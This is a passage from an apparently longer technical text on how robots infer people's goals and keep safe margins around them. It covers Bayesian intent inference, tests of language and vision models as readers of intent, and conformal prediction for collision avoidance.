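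An error in β is harmless by this measure. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that such an error leaves the inferred ranking of policies unchanged, because a wrong β only stretches or shrinks all the scores. The proof assumes that the robot knows the person's policy, so it is consistent with the corridor example, where doubling β halved the number of steps the robot needed. That robot had seen only a few steps and had to decide how confident to be.

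*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an encouraging result for a person whose behaviour in every environment fits some reward function close to her true one. The reward function the robot learns then works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This covers somebody who is slightly wrong about the aim of a task, or more erratic than the robot expects. It probably does not cover somebody who misjudges how slippery the floor is, because her mistakes would look like different goals in different rooms.

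### When irrational people are easier to read

Both the kind and the size of a robot's mistake about a person matter. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the robot knew the exact bias, almost every type, at some setting, made the person's wants easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to read.

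In a driving example from Chan and colleagues, a car has to merge and a robot has to infer how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether she values speed a little or a lot, so the robot can't tell which from her driving. A short-sighted driver swings off the road to overtake if she wants to go fast, and merges normally if she cares less about speed. With four possible reward functions, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the robot's uncertainty about which one she had, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed about 0.3%.

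Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might work in a simulator, but in this example the informative behaviour is driving off the road, which would be dangerous in a real car.

The benefit disappears if the robot gets the bias wrong. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. The robot assumes she considered both and concludes the distant reward can't be worth much more.

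This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results, because treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted is not a small error. Chan and colleagues also found that a rough idea of the bias is often enough. A robot that knew somebody was short-sighted did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, even if it got the degree or kind of short-sightedness wrong. All of this came from simulations, because with real people the experimenters would have had to infer the true wants themselves, using the kind of assumptions they were trying to test. This problem affects the whole field.

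### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about what a person could have chosen. For example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed a cheaper, fuller bag in a dull packet. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

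Suppose the robot starts out giving equal probability to two possibilities, that she likes flashy packets or that she likes good value. The packet she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0, and β is 2. After she buys the flashy packet once, the robot is 88% sure that she likes flashy packets. If it allowed a 50% chance that she never saw the dull packet, it would be only about 63% sure. Watching her buy the same packet every week would add little if she never looks at the other shelf.

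Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error in four simulated grids containing lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They varied both the routes open to the simulated person and the routes the robot thought were open to her. The regret in the table is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew her real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

| Who had the best route as an option | The robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
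|---|---|---|
| Both | Robot's leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Both | Robot's has extra routes | −0.04 |
| Both | Each has routes the other lacks | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's list | Robot's has extra routes | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's list | Each has routes the other lacks | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with high regret, the worst with a regret of almost 25 points. In these cases, the person has only bad routes and takes the least bad one. The robot has no information about her other bad routes and assumes she turned down several good ones, so it infers that she likes long walks through lava when she actually dislikes them.

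Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options to make that last case less likely, but their own peanut example shows that this isn't always enough. In that example, the robot's list includes everything the shopper could have bought, plus one extra bag. The robot still infers the opposite of what she wants because she had only one real option. It also needs to know which options she noticed.

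*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a related problem, where someone demonstrates a task without thinking about every aspect of it. It gives each feature of the task its own rationality coefficient, so that if the person wasn't attending to a feature, their careless handling of it is treated as weak evidence of what they want. For a shopper, price might have a low coefficient and packaging a high one. The method sets the high and low values using simulated people, so it still depends on a model of how people pay attention.

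### Try several models on the same behaviour

A designer can test how much an inference depends on the model by changing the model while keeping the observed behaviour fixed. In the corridor, doubling β raised the robot's estimate of the probability that the woman wanted door A, but adding a third door beyond A roughly halved it. If all these models are plausible, a robot that plans to cross just beyond A should use the lowest estimate.

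The designer can test inferred wants the same way, by rerunning the inference with a shorter planning horizon, a different discount rate or a shorter list of options, and checking whether the robot would still do the same thing. If it would hand over the same cup under every model, the differences between the models don't matter for that decision. If one plausible model would lead it to hide the kettle, the robot needs better evidence before it touches the kettle.

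Skalse and Abate similarly recommend examining learned reward functions carefully, combining them with other sources of information, and using planners that allow for errors in the reward. These checks cover only errors somebody has thought of.

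## Test language and vision models as readers of intent

Designers cannot anticipate every mistake a person might make, but large language models have learned from a huge amount of writing about people making mistakes. Some roboticists now describe a scene to such a model and ask what the person in it wants or will do next. Others use vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Both kinds of model can respond to situations nobody prepared them for.

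### What happens to the assumptions

For the corridor with two doors, the designer had to list the goals, choose a prior and β, and give every step a value. A language model needs much less input from the designer. If the designer mentions that the woman is carrying a dirty plate and that door A leads to a kitchen, the model will probably favour door A, even without a rule linking plates to kitchens.

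The model still relies on assumptions about what people usually want and how efficiently they pursue it. These are now hidden among the billions of numbers it learned in training, so the designer can't look up β, or double it to see whether the robot would act differently. The designer can reword the question or switch models, but either change may alter several assumptions at once.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means the model can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. It presumably learned them from what people have written about each other. That could well be a better source than a roboticist's guess, but it also contains the errors people share.

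### One current design, step by step

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, kept the Bayesian calculation and used a language model for the part hardest to write by hand. In their task, a person and a robot arm take turns building a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of the finished structure from their own side and can't see the other's, so the robot has to infer the person's picture from what the person does and says. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as in the corridor, so it needs to know, for each possible picture, the probability that someone with that picture would do or say what the person just did or said. To find that probability with the Boltzmann-rational model, the robot might have to solve a separate planning problem for every picture.

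For each possible picture, the robot instead gives the language model that picture and the structure as the person sees it, and asks which moves somebody with that picture would plausibly make. The language model then compares the suggested moves with the person's actual ones and gives each picture a compatibility score, which replaces the probability. The robot uses the updated belief to choose its next move and to talk to the person. Before it moves, a rule-based program checks that the piece is available, fits inside the grid, overlaps nothing and has support underneath. If the move fails any check, the program sends it back with the reason.

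Each of the four possible pictures starts at 25%. If the scores after some moves are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the belief in the first picture rises to 60%, and a second set of identical scores raises it to about 86%. These figures are right only if people with the first picture are six times as likely to make those moves as people with the third. Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibrating the estimates to future work.

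The method may also produce overconfident beliefs. Each comparison covers all the person's moves so far, so if the robot multiplies the new score by a belief that already reflects the earlier moves, it counts those moves twice. In the corridor, counting every step twice would have the same effect as doubling β.

Five graduate students tried the system, which ran on GPT-5.4 nano, chosen for its low cost and short delays. They needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 with a version that did not estimate their picture. The robot's average belief in the correct picture rose after each update. But the correct picture was always among the four it considered, and an average difference of 1.2 steps is weak evidence with only five people.

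A third version learned by self-play, and four of the five students gave up on it in frustration. In simulation, two self-play policies finished the task together in all ten attempts, but a self-play policy paired with a language-model planner failed all ten. Self-play driving showed the same over-reliance on familiar partners.

### Altered scenes in 2024

In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked whether a robot could use GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to predict how a human observer would see its behaviour. They wrote 20 situations, covering four kinds of behaviour in each of five settings. Behaviour is explicable if it matches what the observer expects, legible if it reveals the robot's goal, predictable if it reveals how the robot will carry on, and obfuscatory if it hides the goal. In one situation, a robot called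 Fetch must take a block to a place on its left or its right. It picks up the block and steps left, which is legible.

GPT-4 did much better than chance on the original situations, and human participants mostly agreed with its explanations. But its accuracy fell for all four kinds of behaviour when Verma and colleagues added irrelevant details. They also tested versions stating that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer, and GPT-4 gave that answer in only 1 of the 20 situations. It also changed its answers when asked the same question ten times.

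For comparison, 20 people watched videos of a real Fetch robot. When the robot wore a label, in print too small to read, saying the robot was not legible, 85% still judged its behaviour correctly. When the experimenters blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images responded that it could not see the blurred robot, but still gave the wrong answer about the robot's behaviour.

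These tests were harsh in places. The main repetition test used the highest randomness setting, at which some inconsistency is expected. Somebody who can't see a robot could reasonably answer "no" when asked whether its plan is legible, as a quarter of the participants did. The score of 1 in 20 therefore counts against GPT-4 only to the extent that it answered "yes". The human comparison covered just one of the 20 situations.

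The answer key is also questionable. In a separate study of the original situations, 100 people matched it only 44% of the time on average for explicable behaviour, below the 50% expected by chance. The key is meant to capture how people would see a robot, so if most people disagree with it, it is probably wrong.

The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reports that most authors are sceptical about theory of mind in language models, but some of the studies behind that view tested models as old as Llama 2.

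### Knowing what somebody sees and using it

GPT-4's answers about the blurred robot suggest that a model can state a fact about somebody's view and then fail to use it. A robot that watches Maxi come home for his chocolate has to state that he thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, predict that he will look there, and respond well, perhaps by telling him where it really is. A robot that succeeds at one of these steps may still fail at the next.

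*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from an earlier benchmark, SimpleToM, in which GPT-4o was far better at saying what a character was aware of than at predicting what the character would do. When models were given their own answers about the character's awareness, their predictions of the character's behaviour changed by 30 to 33 percentage points.

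Guo and colleagues' own test, from October 2026, adapts the director game that Keysar and colleagues played with adults. Each model receives a picture of three or four numbered blocks on a table, with a director facing it from the far side. A partition hides the largest block from the director, who says "move the largest block". The expected answer is the largest block the director can see. Each model answered every version of the prompt five times for each of 160 scenes. Some versions began with a question about which blocks the director could see.

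The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block. In the last column, the prompt also stated that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and is referring only to visible ones.

| Model | Request only | Asked first what the director sees | Asked first, and told what the director knows and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
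| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 0.25% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |

The models mostly answered the extra question correctly, but it made seven of them choose the wrong block more often. Guo and colleagues think it changed how the models interpreted the request. After a question about the director's view, a question about which block the model will move may seem to be about the model's own view. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning fits this explanation. In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose a hidden block after the extra question, it wrote that the director couldn't see the block. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?"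 instead also reduced the error in all six GPT models that showed the effect.

They conclude that a model may be able to use another person's perspective even if it makes a wrong choice after a correct report. That seems right, especially as people sometimes refer to things they can't see, but a robot that misreads the request will still move the wrong block.

A designer who adds "Which objects can the user see?" to a robot's prompt as a precaution might make the robot perform worse. But in a similar test by Kejia Zhang and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues cite, asking first raised the average share of correct moves across nine models from 12.0% to 59.3%. Because the effect can go either way, the designer has to test the exact prompt the robot will use.

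Even when told what the director knows, the six GPT models still made errors, choosing the right block in between 53% and 96% of replies. When they were wrong, they mostly chose the visible block with the highest number painted on it.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT model in the test, mistakenly chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies. But GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the same generation, chose it 78.3% of the time after the extra question. Mangalindan and colleagues used a small model because robots often need quick answers. A good score from the largest model may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model used in a robot will perform.

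### Predicting what people will do

Researchers have mainly used pedestrians to test how well language and vision models predict real people's behaviour. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *GPT-4V Takes the Wheel* that GPT-4V predicted pedestrian behaviour with 57% accuracy without training on the task, compared with 70% for the best specialised models. GPT-4V had trouble detecting smaller pedestrians and judging pedestrians' motion relative to the car.

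*OmniPredict* applied the newer GPT-4o to JAAD, a standard pedestrian dataset, and reached 67%, also without training on the task. SciTechDaily reports that this beat the latest models by 10%. However, Huang and colleagues give a higher figure, 70%, for specialised models, so the two comparisons probably used different models or different tests. SciTechDaily also describes OmniPredict as a research model that is not ready for use on roads.

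Average accuracy means little here without knowing how many of the pedestrians crossed, as with the man who rarely steps back from the counter. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that large multimodal models with well-designed prompts can predict crossings reliably. For use in a car, that claim would need to include a limit on how often the model misses someone about to step out.

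A robot could also respond to the reactions of bystanders, who may notice danger before it does. Infobae reports on *Bad Idea or Good Prediction?*, a Cornell University study by María Teresa Parreira, Wendy Ju and colleagues, presented at the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference. The researchers showed six vision-language models short videos, such as a small child carrying an overfull cup of coffee, and asked whether each would end well or badly. The best open model was right 70% of the time and the best closed one about 63%, which is similar to the average person's accuracy.

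The researchers then showed the models only the faces of people watching those videos. Accuracy fell to between 44.5% and 53.8%, and some models gave the same answer for every video. The faces did contain useful information, since specialised models the team had trained earlier could predict the outcomes from them. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, so newer ones might do better. Even the good results concern how events turn out and not what anyone intended, since a model can predict that the coffee will spill without inferring where the child is taking it.

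More recent models still struggle with simple judgements of intent. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) compared people with vision-language models, including Qwen3.8-Max, at predicting from a robot's viewpoint who was going to interact with it. People did this with little effort, though not perfectly. The models often only detected who was approaching, which would wrongly include a man heading for the fridge behind the robot. Larger models were not clearly better.

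When one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B, reasoned before answering, it anticipated 72% of interactions, up from 36%. But it took more than four times as long, and judging from the scores, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about 50% to 35%. These results are preliminary, but the delay matters because the person keeps walking while the model reasons.

A robot also needs to detect when its prediction is doubtful. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that researchers have mainly checked whether a model ranks the right action at or near the top, and have rarely checked whether its confidence is low while several actions are still plausible.

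### Acting well on the prediction

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tests whether models can turn beliefs into behaviour that influences someone else. Two model-controlled characters share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. The first character knows which one, and must either help the second find the money or mislead them. The characters move, look around and change their expressions for ten rounds, and talk in every third round. At the end, the box nearer to the second character opens.

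Each model played 200 games. Most did not make the first character move or look consistently towards either box. InternVL3.5-14B produced consistent signals when the characters were cooperating, but the second character's final position was almost unrelated to them. Some models favoured one box regardless of what happened, which can produce a respectable score when the money is in that box. Only PCM-LLM, the team's own system with a purpose-built theory-of-mind module, succeeded in every condition.

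The paper's title suggests that the models had the right beliefs but failed to act on them. That is plausible, since the software gave each character a structured summary of beliefs and observations, but the main measures score signals and outcomes rather than the models' beliefs. Yan and colleagues had no human players for comparison, and they tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models.

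*MindPower* and its successor, MindHelper, come closer to what a household robot would have to do. For each of MindPower's 590 videos, a model writes down what it perceives, what the person believes, wants and intends, and what the robot should do. One measure scores how closely the proposed actions match the wording and order of a reference answer. A model could therefore lose marks for telling somebody where an apple is if the reference answer is to fetch it.

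MindHelper avoids part of this problem by carrying out the actions and checking whether they worked. GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in 10.59% of the episodes that called for help, and completed the task in 3.80% of episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro never stepped in at the right time and completed the task in 2.25%. The system built by Zhang and colleagues completed 14.36%, which fell to zero when they removed its record of what each person believed. Their system needed to track beliefs, but doing so usually didn't lead to useful help.

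MindHelper also rewards waiting in situations like one that would be dangerous around hazards. In one episode, David wrongly believes he knows where an apple is, and the robot is supposed to stay out of the way until he fails to find it. Waiting is reasonable there because the worst outcome is a missing apple. But a woman who hasn't seen a ball on the floor walks normally until she trips over it, so a robot that follows the same rule would act too late. A team building a robot like Shadow would need a test that rewards stepping in before the person runs into trouble.

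Newer models may do better, but there seem to be no published MindHelper scores for GPT-6 Astra or others of its generation. Zhang and colleagues tested two models in the part of their system that decides whether to update a belief, reason, act or do nothing. GPT-5.5 chose correctly 89.71% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 88.76%. When decisions to do nothing were excluded, the figures were 64.14% and 60.54%. The stronger model made little difference there, but the choice of model mattered far more in Guo and colleagues' test. A team that changes the model in its robot therefore has to repeat the tests. It may have to repeat them even if it changes nothing, because companies can update closed models after a robot has passed.

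## Notice a failing prediction and widen the margin

Even a model that passes its tests will sometimes be wrong about the person in front of the robot. The robot can find this out quickly, because it can check each prediction about the next second against what the person does in that second. If the person keeps doing things to which the model assigned a low probability, the robot can rely on the model less and leave more room.

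### Treat β as confidence in the model

In the corridor example, β described how strongly the woman favoured better actions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses it to describe how far the robot should trust its model of her. If she swerves on her way to door A, she may be avoiding a spill the robot hasn't detected, which would make her sensible steps look irrational to it. Whatever the reason, the robot's predictions about her have become less reliable.

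The robot considers several values of β, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities after every step it observes:

b_new(β) = P(a | s, g, β) × b_old(β) / Σ P(a | s, g, β′) × b_old(β′)

Here b_old(β) and b_new(β) are the probabilities of a value of β before and after the step. P(a | s, g, β) is the Boltzmann-rational probability of that step, and the sum runs over every value β′ the robot considers. About ten values are enough.

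Suppose the robot expects the woman to go to door A and considers only β = 0 and β = 2, giving each a starting probability of 50%. At β = 0 she steps towards A half the time, and at β = 2 she does so 88% of the time. After three steps towards A, the probability of β = 2 is 85%, and the robot gives her next step an 82% chance of being towards A. If she then turns round and takes three steps back, the probability of β = 2 falls to 7%, and the chance that her next step is towards A falls to 53%.

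A long run of good predictions would slow this down. If she had taken ten steps towards A before turning, the robot would need to see four steps back before the probability of β = 2 fell below half. Fisac and colleagues therefore give old evidence less weight by moving the probabilities slightly towards equality between observations. If the robot moved them a tenth of the way each time, two steps back would be enough, however long she had walked straight.

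To look further ahead, the robot repeats the prediction from every position the woman might reach. This gives a narrow band of likely positions when β is high and a wide cloud when β is low. But a wider cloud doesn't raise the estimated risk everywhere. The chance that she will be four steps closer to A after her next four steps is 60% at β = 2 but only 6% at β = 0. A robot that planned to cross at that spot would calculate a lower risk after losing confidence in its model.

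### Forty-eight walks past a quadcopter

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They replayed each recording while a simulated four-rotor drone flew to a set destination. The drone rejected any point on its route where the estimated chance of a collision was above 1%. They compared inferred β with β fixed at 0.05, which treats people as almost random, and at 10, which treats them as almost perfectly efficient.

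| Setting | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a goal the robot knows | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Same walk, around a coffee spill the robot doesn't know about | Greater with inferred β than with either fixed value | Shorter with inferred β |
| Walk to two known goals, then to one the robot doesn't know | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

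The second row is good evidence for the method. Surprisingly, the robot with β fixed at 0.05, which was meant to be the unsure one, also came closer to people than the robot that inferred β. A possible reason, based on the corridor calculation, is that somebody who moves at random mostly stays near where she started, so a robot that predicts random movement leaves too little room for somebody walking steadily. In the third setting, inferring β saved time without increasing the distance from the person.

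The unknown goal in that setting was also easy to notice because it was the person's starting point, so she had to turn back to reach it. Someone heading for the unlisted door C doesn't turn back, so the robot is most confident just before its prediction fails.

Fisac and colleagues assume that people do not react to the robot, and the recorded walkers could not react to it. They argue that a person who avoids the robot only adds to the safety margin. That is reasonable for a small drone that people can see coming, but a startled person might step into its path.

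Their collision estimate is also too low by design. To save time, the robot uses the highest risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole route. A route with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass the 1% limit, although the total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but argue that neighbouring risks overlap and that the robot keeps replanning as new predictions arrive. Replanning helps only if the robot still has time to get out of the way. The 1% limit is also a hundred times looser than the 1 in 10,000 suggested earlier for a heavy robot in a kitchen.

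### Faster updates and other predictors

The calculation in early versions of the method took so long that robots had to move slowly and could handle at most two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run it on a graphics processor in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their software simulates many copies of each person at once, each with its own goal and value of β, and makes new predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than on an ordinary processor. They used it to drive a real robot among several people.

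The extra speed lets the robot respond sooner after somebody changes course, but it does not help if the person's goal is missing from the list. Someone must also still choose how much risk is acceptable. For example, in one planner that Lu and colleagues describe, the heavy penalty for a possible collision applies only when the estimated probability reaches 10%.

A robot can apply the same idea to a neural network that has no list of goals. In an example from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a robot car was crossing a junction at 21 metres per second with the right of way when another car pulled out past a stop line. The network had predicted that this car would wait, based on the stationary cars around it. When the robot car tracked its confidence in the network, it detected the possible collision 47.8 metres from the stop line, a little over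 two seconds away. Without that check, it detected the danger at 5.83 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. This is a single scene, so it doesn't show how often the check would help.

Some networks also estimate their own uncertainty. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, had a network predict where a person's hand would go and how uncertain each predicted position was. A robot arm kept further from the hand when uncertainty was high. In tests with people and with a mechanical hand that could repeat its movements exactly, the hand and the arm came too close far less often than with earlier methods.

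The arm's margin is only as good as the network's estimate of its uncertainty. Neural networks are often miscalibrated even in conditions like those they were trained in, as Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) point out in *SPARC*, which presents a method for forecasting body movement. A designer can correct for this by measuring the errors in the network's past predictions.

### Build a margin from past errors

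Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region that should contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. Suppose a robot has passed the man at the kitchen counter nine times, and each time it predicted where he would be one second later. The errors, in centimetres and in order of size, were

4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 15, 21, 38.

The designer wants a circle around the next prediction that will contain him at least 80% of the time. With K past errors and an acceptable miss rate ε, the radius is the kth smallest error, where

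k = (K + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the radius is 21 cm. For 90%, k is 9 and the radius is 38 cm. For 95%, k is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine errors, too few to support a 95% guarantee, so the rule gives an infinite circle. For the kitchen limit of 1 in 10,000, the designer would need at least 9,999 past errors.

The rule works because, if the tenth pass is like the first nine, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten errors. It has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest, and otherwise it is no bigger than 38 cm. If the robot must stay 50 cm from the man, it can therefore stay 88 cm from his predicted position and keep the required distance at least 90% of the time.

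This holds for any predictor, even a very bad one, which will have large errors and require a wide circle. The designer doesn't have to list the man's goals or assume that he is efficient. That is an advantage over inferring β, which measures how well a particular theory of the person fits.

However, the 90% is an average over all the sets of nine errors that the designer might have collected, so the circle from any one set may contain the man less often. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for the frequency a designer can count on from one set. With these nine errors, the designer can be 95% confident only that the 38 cm circle will contain the man on at least 72% of later passes. With 1,000 past errors and the same 90% target, the 72% rises to about 88%.

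The frequency is also an average over situations, so a circle that reaches 90% overall could still miss the man whenever he drops a spoon. Some difficult cases can be recognised in advance. In one of the datasets that Hossain and colleagues used, the tenth of cases with the highest uncertainty scores had 1.79 times the average error. They describe a version of their method that bases the margin on this score, which would widen the region for such cases.

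The most demanding condition is exchangeability, which means that every order of the past and new errors is equally likely. This condition fails if nine passes happen on quiet mornings and the tenth happens during a children's party. It also fails if a slow robot makes nine passes and a fast one makes the tenth, provided people react to the robot's speed.

### When the robot changes what people do

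A robot that uses conformal prediction almost always breaks this condition around people. Suppose the designer records the nine errors, calculates the 38 cm circle, then has the robot take a wider path around the man. He sees it coming from a different direction and steps somewhere else. The nine errors come from his behaviour around the old path. If the designer collects new errors and recalculates the circle, the path changes again, and his response may change too.

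*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and demonstrates it with a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away from the car, but the predictor assumes a constant walking speed and direction. Calibrating once with a target of 90% gave a radius of about 0.54, but the pedestrian's path almost never stayed within it.

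Their solution is to change the robot's plan in small stages and collect new errors at each stage. Before each change, the robot adds an allowance for how people might react:

new radius ≥ radius from the latest errors + L × largest change in the plan

L is the most that a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the robot's plan. Suppose the latest errors give a radius of 0.7 metres, the new plan changes the car's speed by at most 0.5 metres per second, and the pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.2 metres for each metre per second of change. The new radius must then be at least 0.8 metres.

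Widening the margin may change the robot's plan, which may change the pedestrian's path again. If each extra 10 cm of margin can shift the pedestrian by 5 cm, the robot needs to add 20 cm to make up a shortfall of 10 cm. If the shift can be 10 cm or more, this calculation no longer gives a safe radius.

In the simulation, the staged method settled at a radius of about 0.78 and kept the pedestrian inside the region at the target rate. But it needs a starting radius that is already safe, new runs at each stage (1,000 in this test), and a value for L, the limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car. Nobody knows that limit for real pedestrians, who don't follow a known formula as the simulated one did. A company could estimate L from recordings, but would then be relying on a model of how people respond.

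The problem is more serious in some settings than in others. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repeated the test with simulated quadcopters, no method led to a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to fly among aircraft that avoid each other, so changes in one aircraft's plan hardly affected them.

Binny and Dixit found that a robot's influence can make a margin too small or too large. In simulations with three vehicles, they aimed for a miss rate of 10%. Calibrating once gave a miss rate of 40.4%, but only 2.33% of runs ended in a collision, because a vehicle can leave its predicted region without hitting anything. Repeating the calibration four times and retraining the predictor each time lowered the miss rate to 7.1%, with no collisions. Without retraining, the miss rate was 11.03%, and the regions started to change again when the process continued.

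With two vehicles, calibrating once made the margin too large. The margin missed only 0.3% of the time, when 15% was acceptable, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. They reached their goals without a collision in 90.5% of runs, compared with 97% when calibration was repeated with retraining.

All these road users were computer programs, which react the same way each time. But the drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' studies gave way less as they got used to the robot car, even though the car's method stayed the same. So a team may have to keep collecting prediction errors after its robot has stopped changing.

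### Relax the assumptions

Two projects from 2026 try to do without exchangeability. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, also change what the margin is meant to limit. Standard conformal prediction counts misses, so being 1 cm outside the circle is as bad as being a metre outside. Conformal risk control limits the average size of a loss, such as the distance by which an error exceeds the margin. In its simplest form, it takes the smallest margin for which

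(sum of past losses + B) / (K + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest loss possible and α is the limit on the average. For the nine errors above, suppose B is 50 cm and α is 7 cm. The smallest suitable margin is 19.5 cm. Only the errors of 21 and 38 cm exceed it, by 1.5 and 18.5 cm, and (20 + 50) / 10 is exactly 7.

Gonzales and colleagues apply this to errors in a safety score, which depends on how far the robot is from a person and how that distance is changing. Each moment in an encounter depends on the one before, so they drop the assumption of exchangeability and give recent errors more weight. This raises the limit on the average loss by an amount that depends on how much conditions have changed. They say this amount is hard to calculate but expect it to be small when conditions change gradually, which is not the case when a person suddenly turns round.

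They then trained a network to choose a margin for each situation and tested it in 500 simulated crowd encounters and 100 head-on ones. The crowd's movements came from a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians.

| Result | No allowance for uncertainty | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in a crowd | 38.8% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Reached the goal in a crowd | 96.4% | 31.6% | 84.8% |
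| Collisions head-on | 16% | 0% | 2% |
| Reached the goal head-on | 100% | 14% | 78% |

In the crowd, adapting the margin led to fewer collisions than the fixed margin and let the robot finish far more often. But the 3% collision rate was still high for a method that aimed at 99% safety, and the robot's rate of safety violations in the crowd was 53.2%, though most violations involved no contact.

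Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that they missed the target and attribute this to errors in the network that chooses the margin. The theoretical guarantee may also be weaker than it seems. Their theorem turns a limit of 0.01 on the average loss into a 99% guarantee only if at least 1 is added to the margin, and the published steps for running the robot do not appear to include this. Gonzales and colleagues also warn that the method will perform worse if conditions in use differ from those in calibration. The pedestrian recordings contained no robots, so they could not show how people respond to one.

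*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses that difference between calibration and use. The robot may work in conditions that differ from those where its designers collected their data, as long as it can observe something that indicates how conditions have changed, such as the density of traffic. A generative model, trained on errors from a range of conditions, produces artificial errors for the condition the robot observes. The robot calculates a conformal region from these and widens it to allow for differences between the artificial errors and real ones.

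They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents and ten sets of shifted conditions, five of them left out of the generative model's training. When the robot planned its whole route at the start, a region based on the original data led to frequent safety violations, and one based on artificial errors but without the extra width still led to some. With the extra width, the robot met the 90% target and was almost perfectly safe in all ten sets of conditions. Replanning along the way also prevented many collisions, even when the regions missed more often than they should.

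The extra width depends on an upper limit for the difference between artificial and real errors. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that limit from data collected in the new conditions or similar ones, so completely unfamiliar situations remain a problem. Generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors raised the planning time from about 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second, long enough for a person walking at 1 metre per second to cover half a metre.

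They leave changes caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work. A shop could use their method to widen a robot's margin at busy times, but it would need new data if customers began to behave differently because of the robot.

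## Limit harm without relying on intent

A margin based on past errors is reliable only while people keep behaving as they did when the designer collected the data. To avoid relying on that, a designer can work out everywhere a person could get to before the robot stops, and keep the robot out of that space. The robot then doesn't have to infer whether the man at the counter wants the fridge, the sink or the door.

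### Check that the robot can always stop

A reachable set contains every state that a person or robot could be in at a given time. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, define it as
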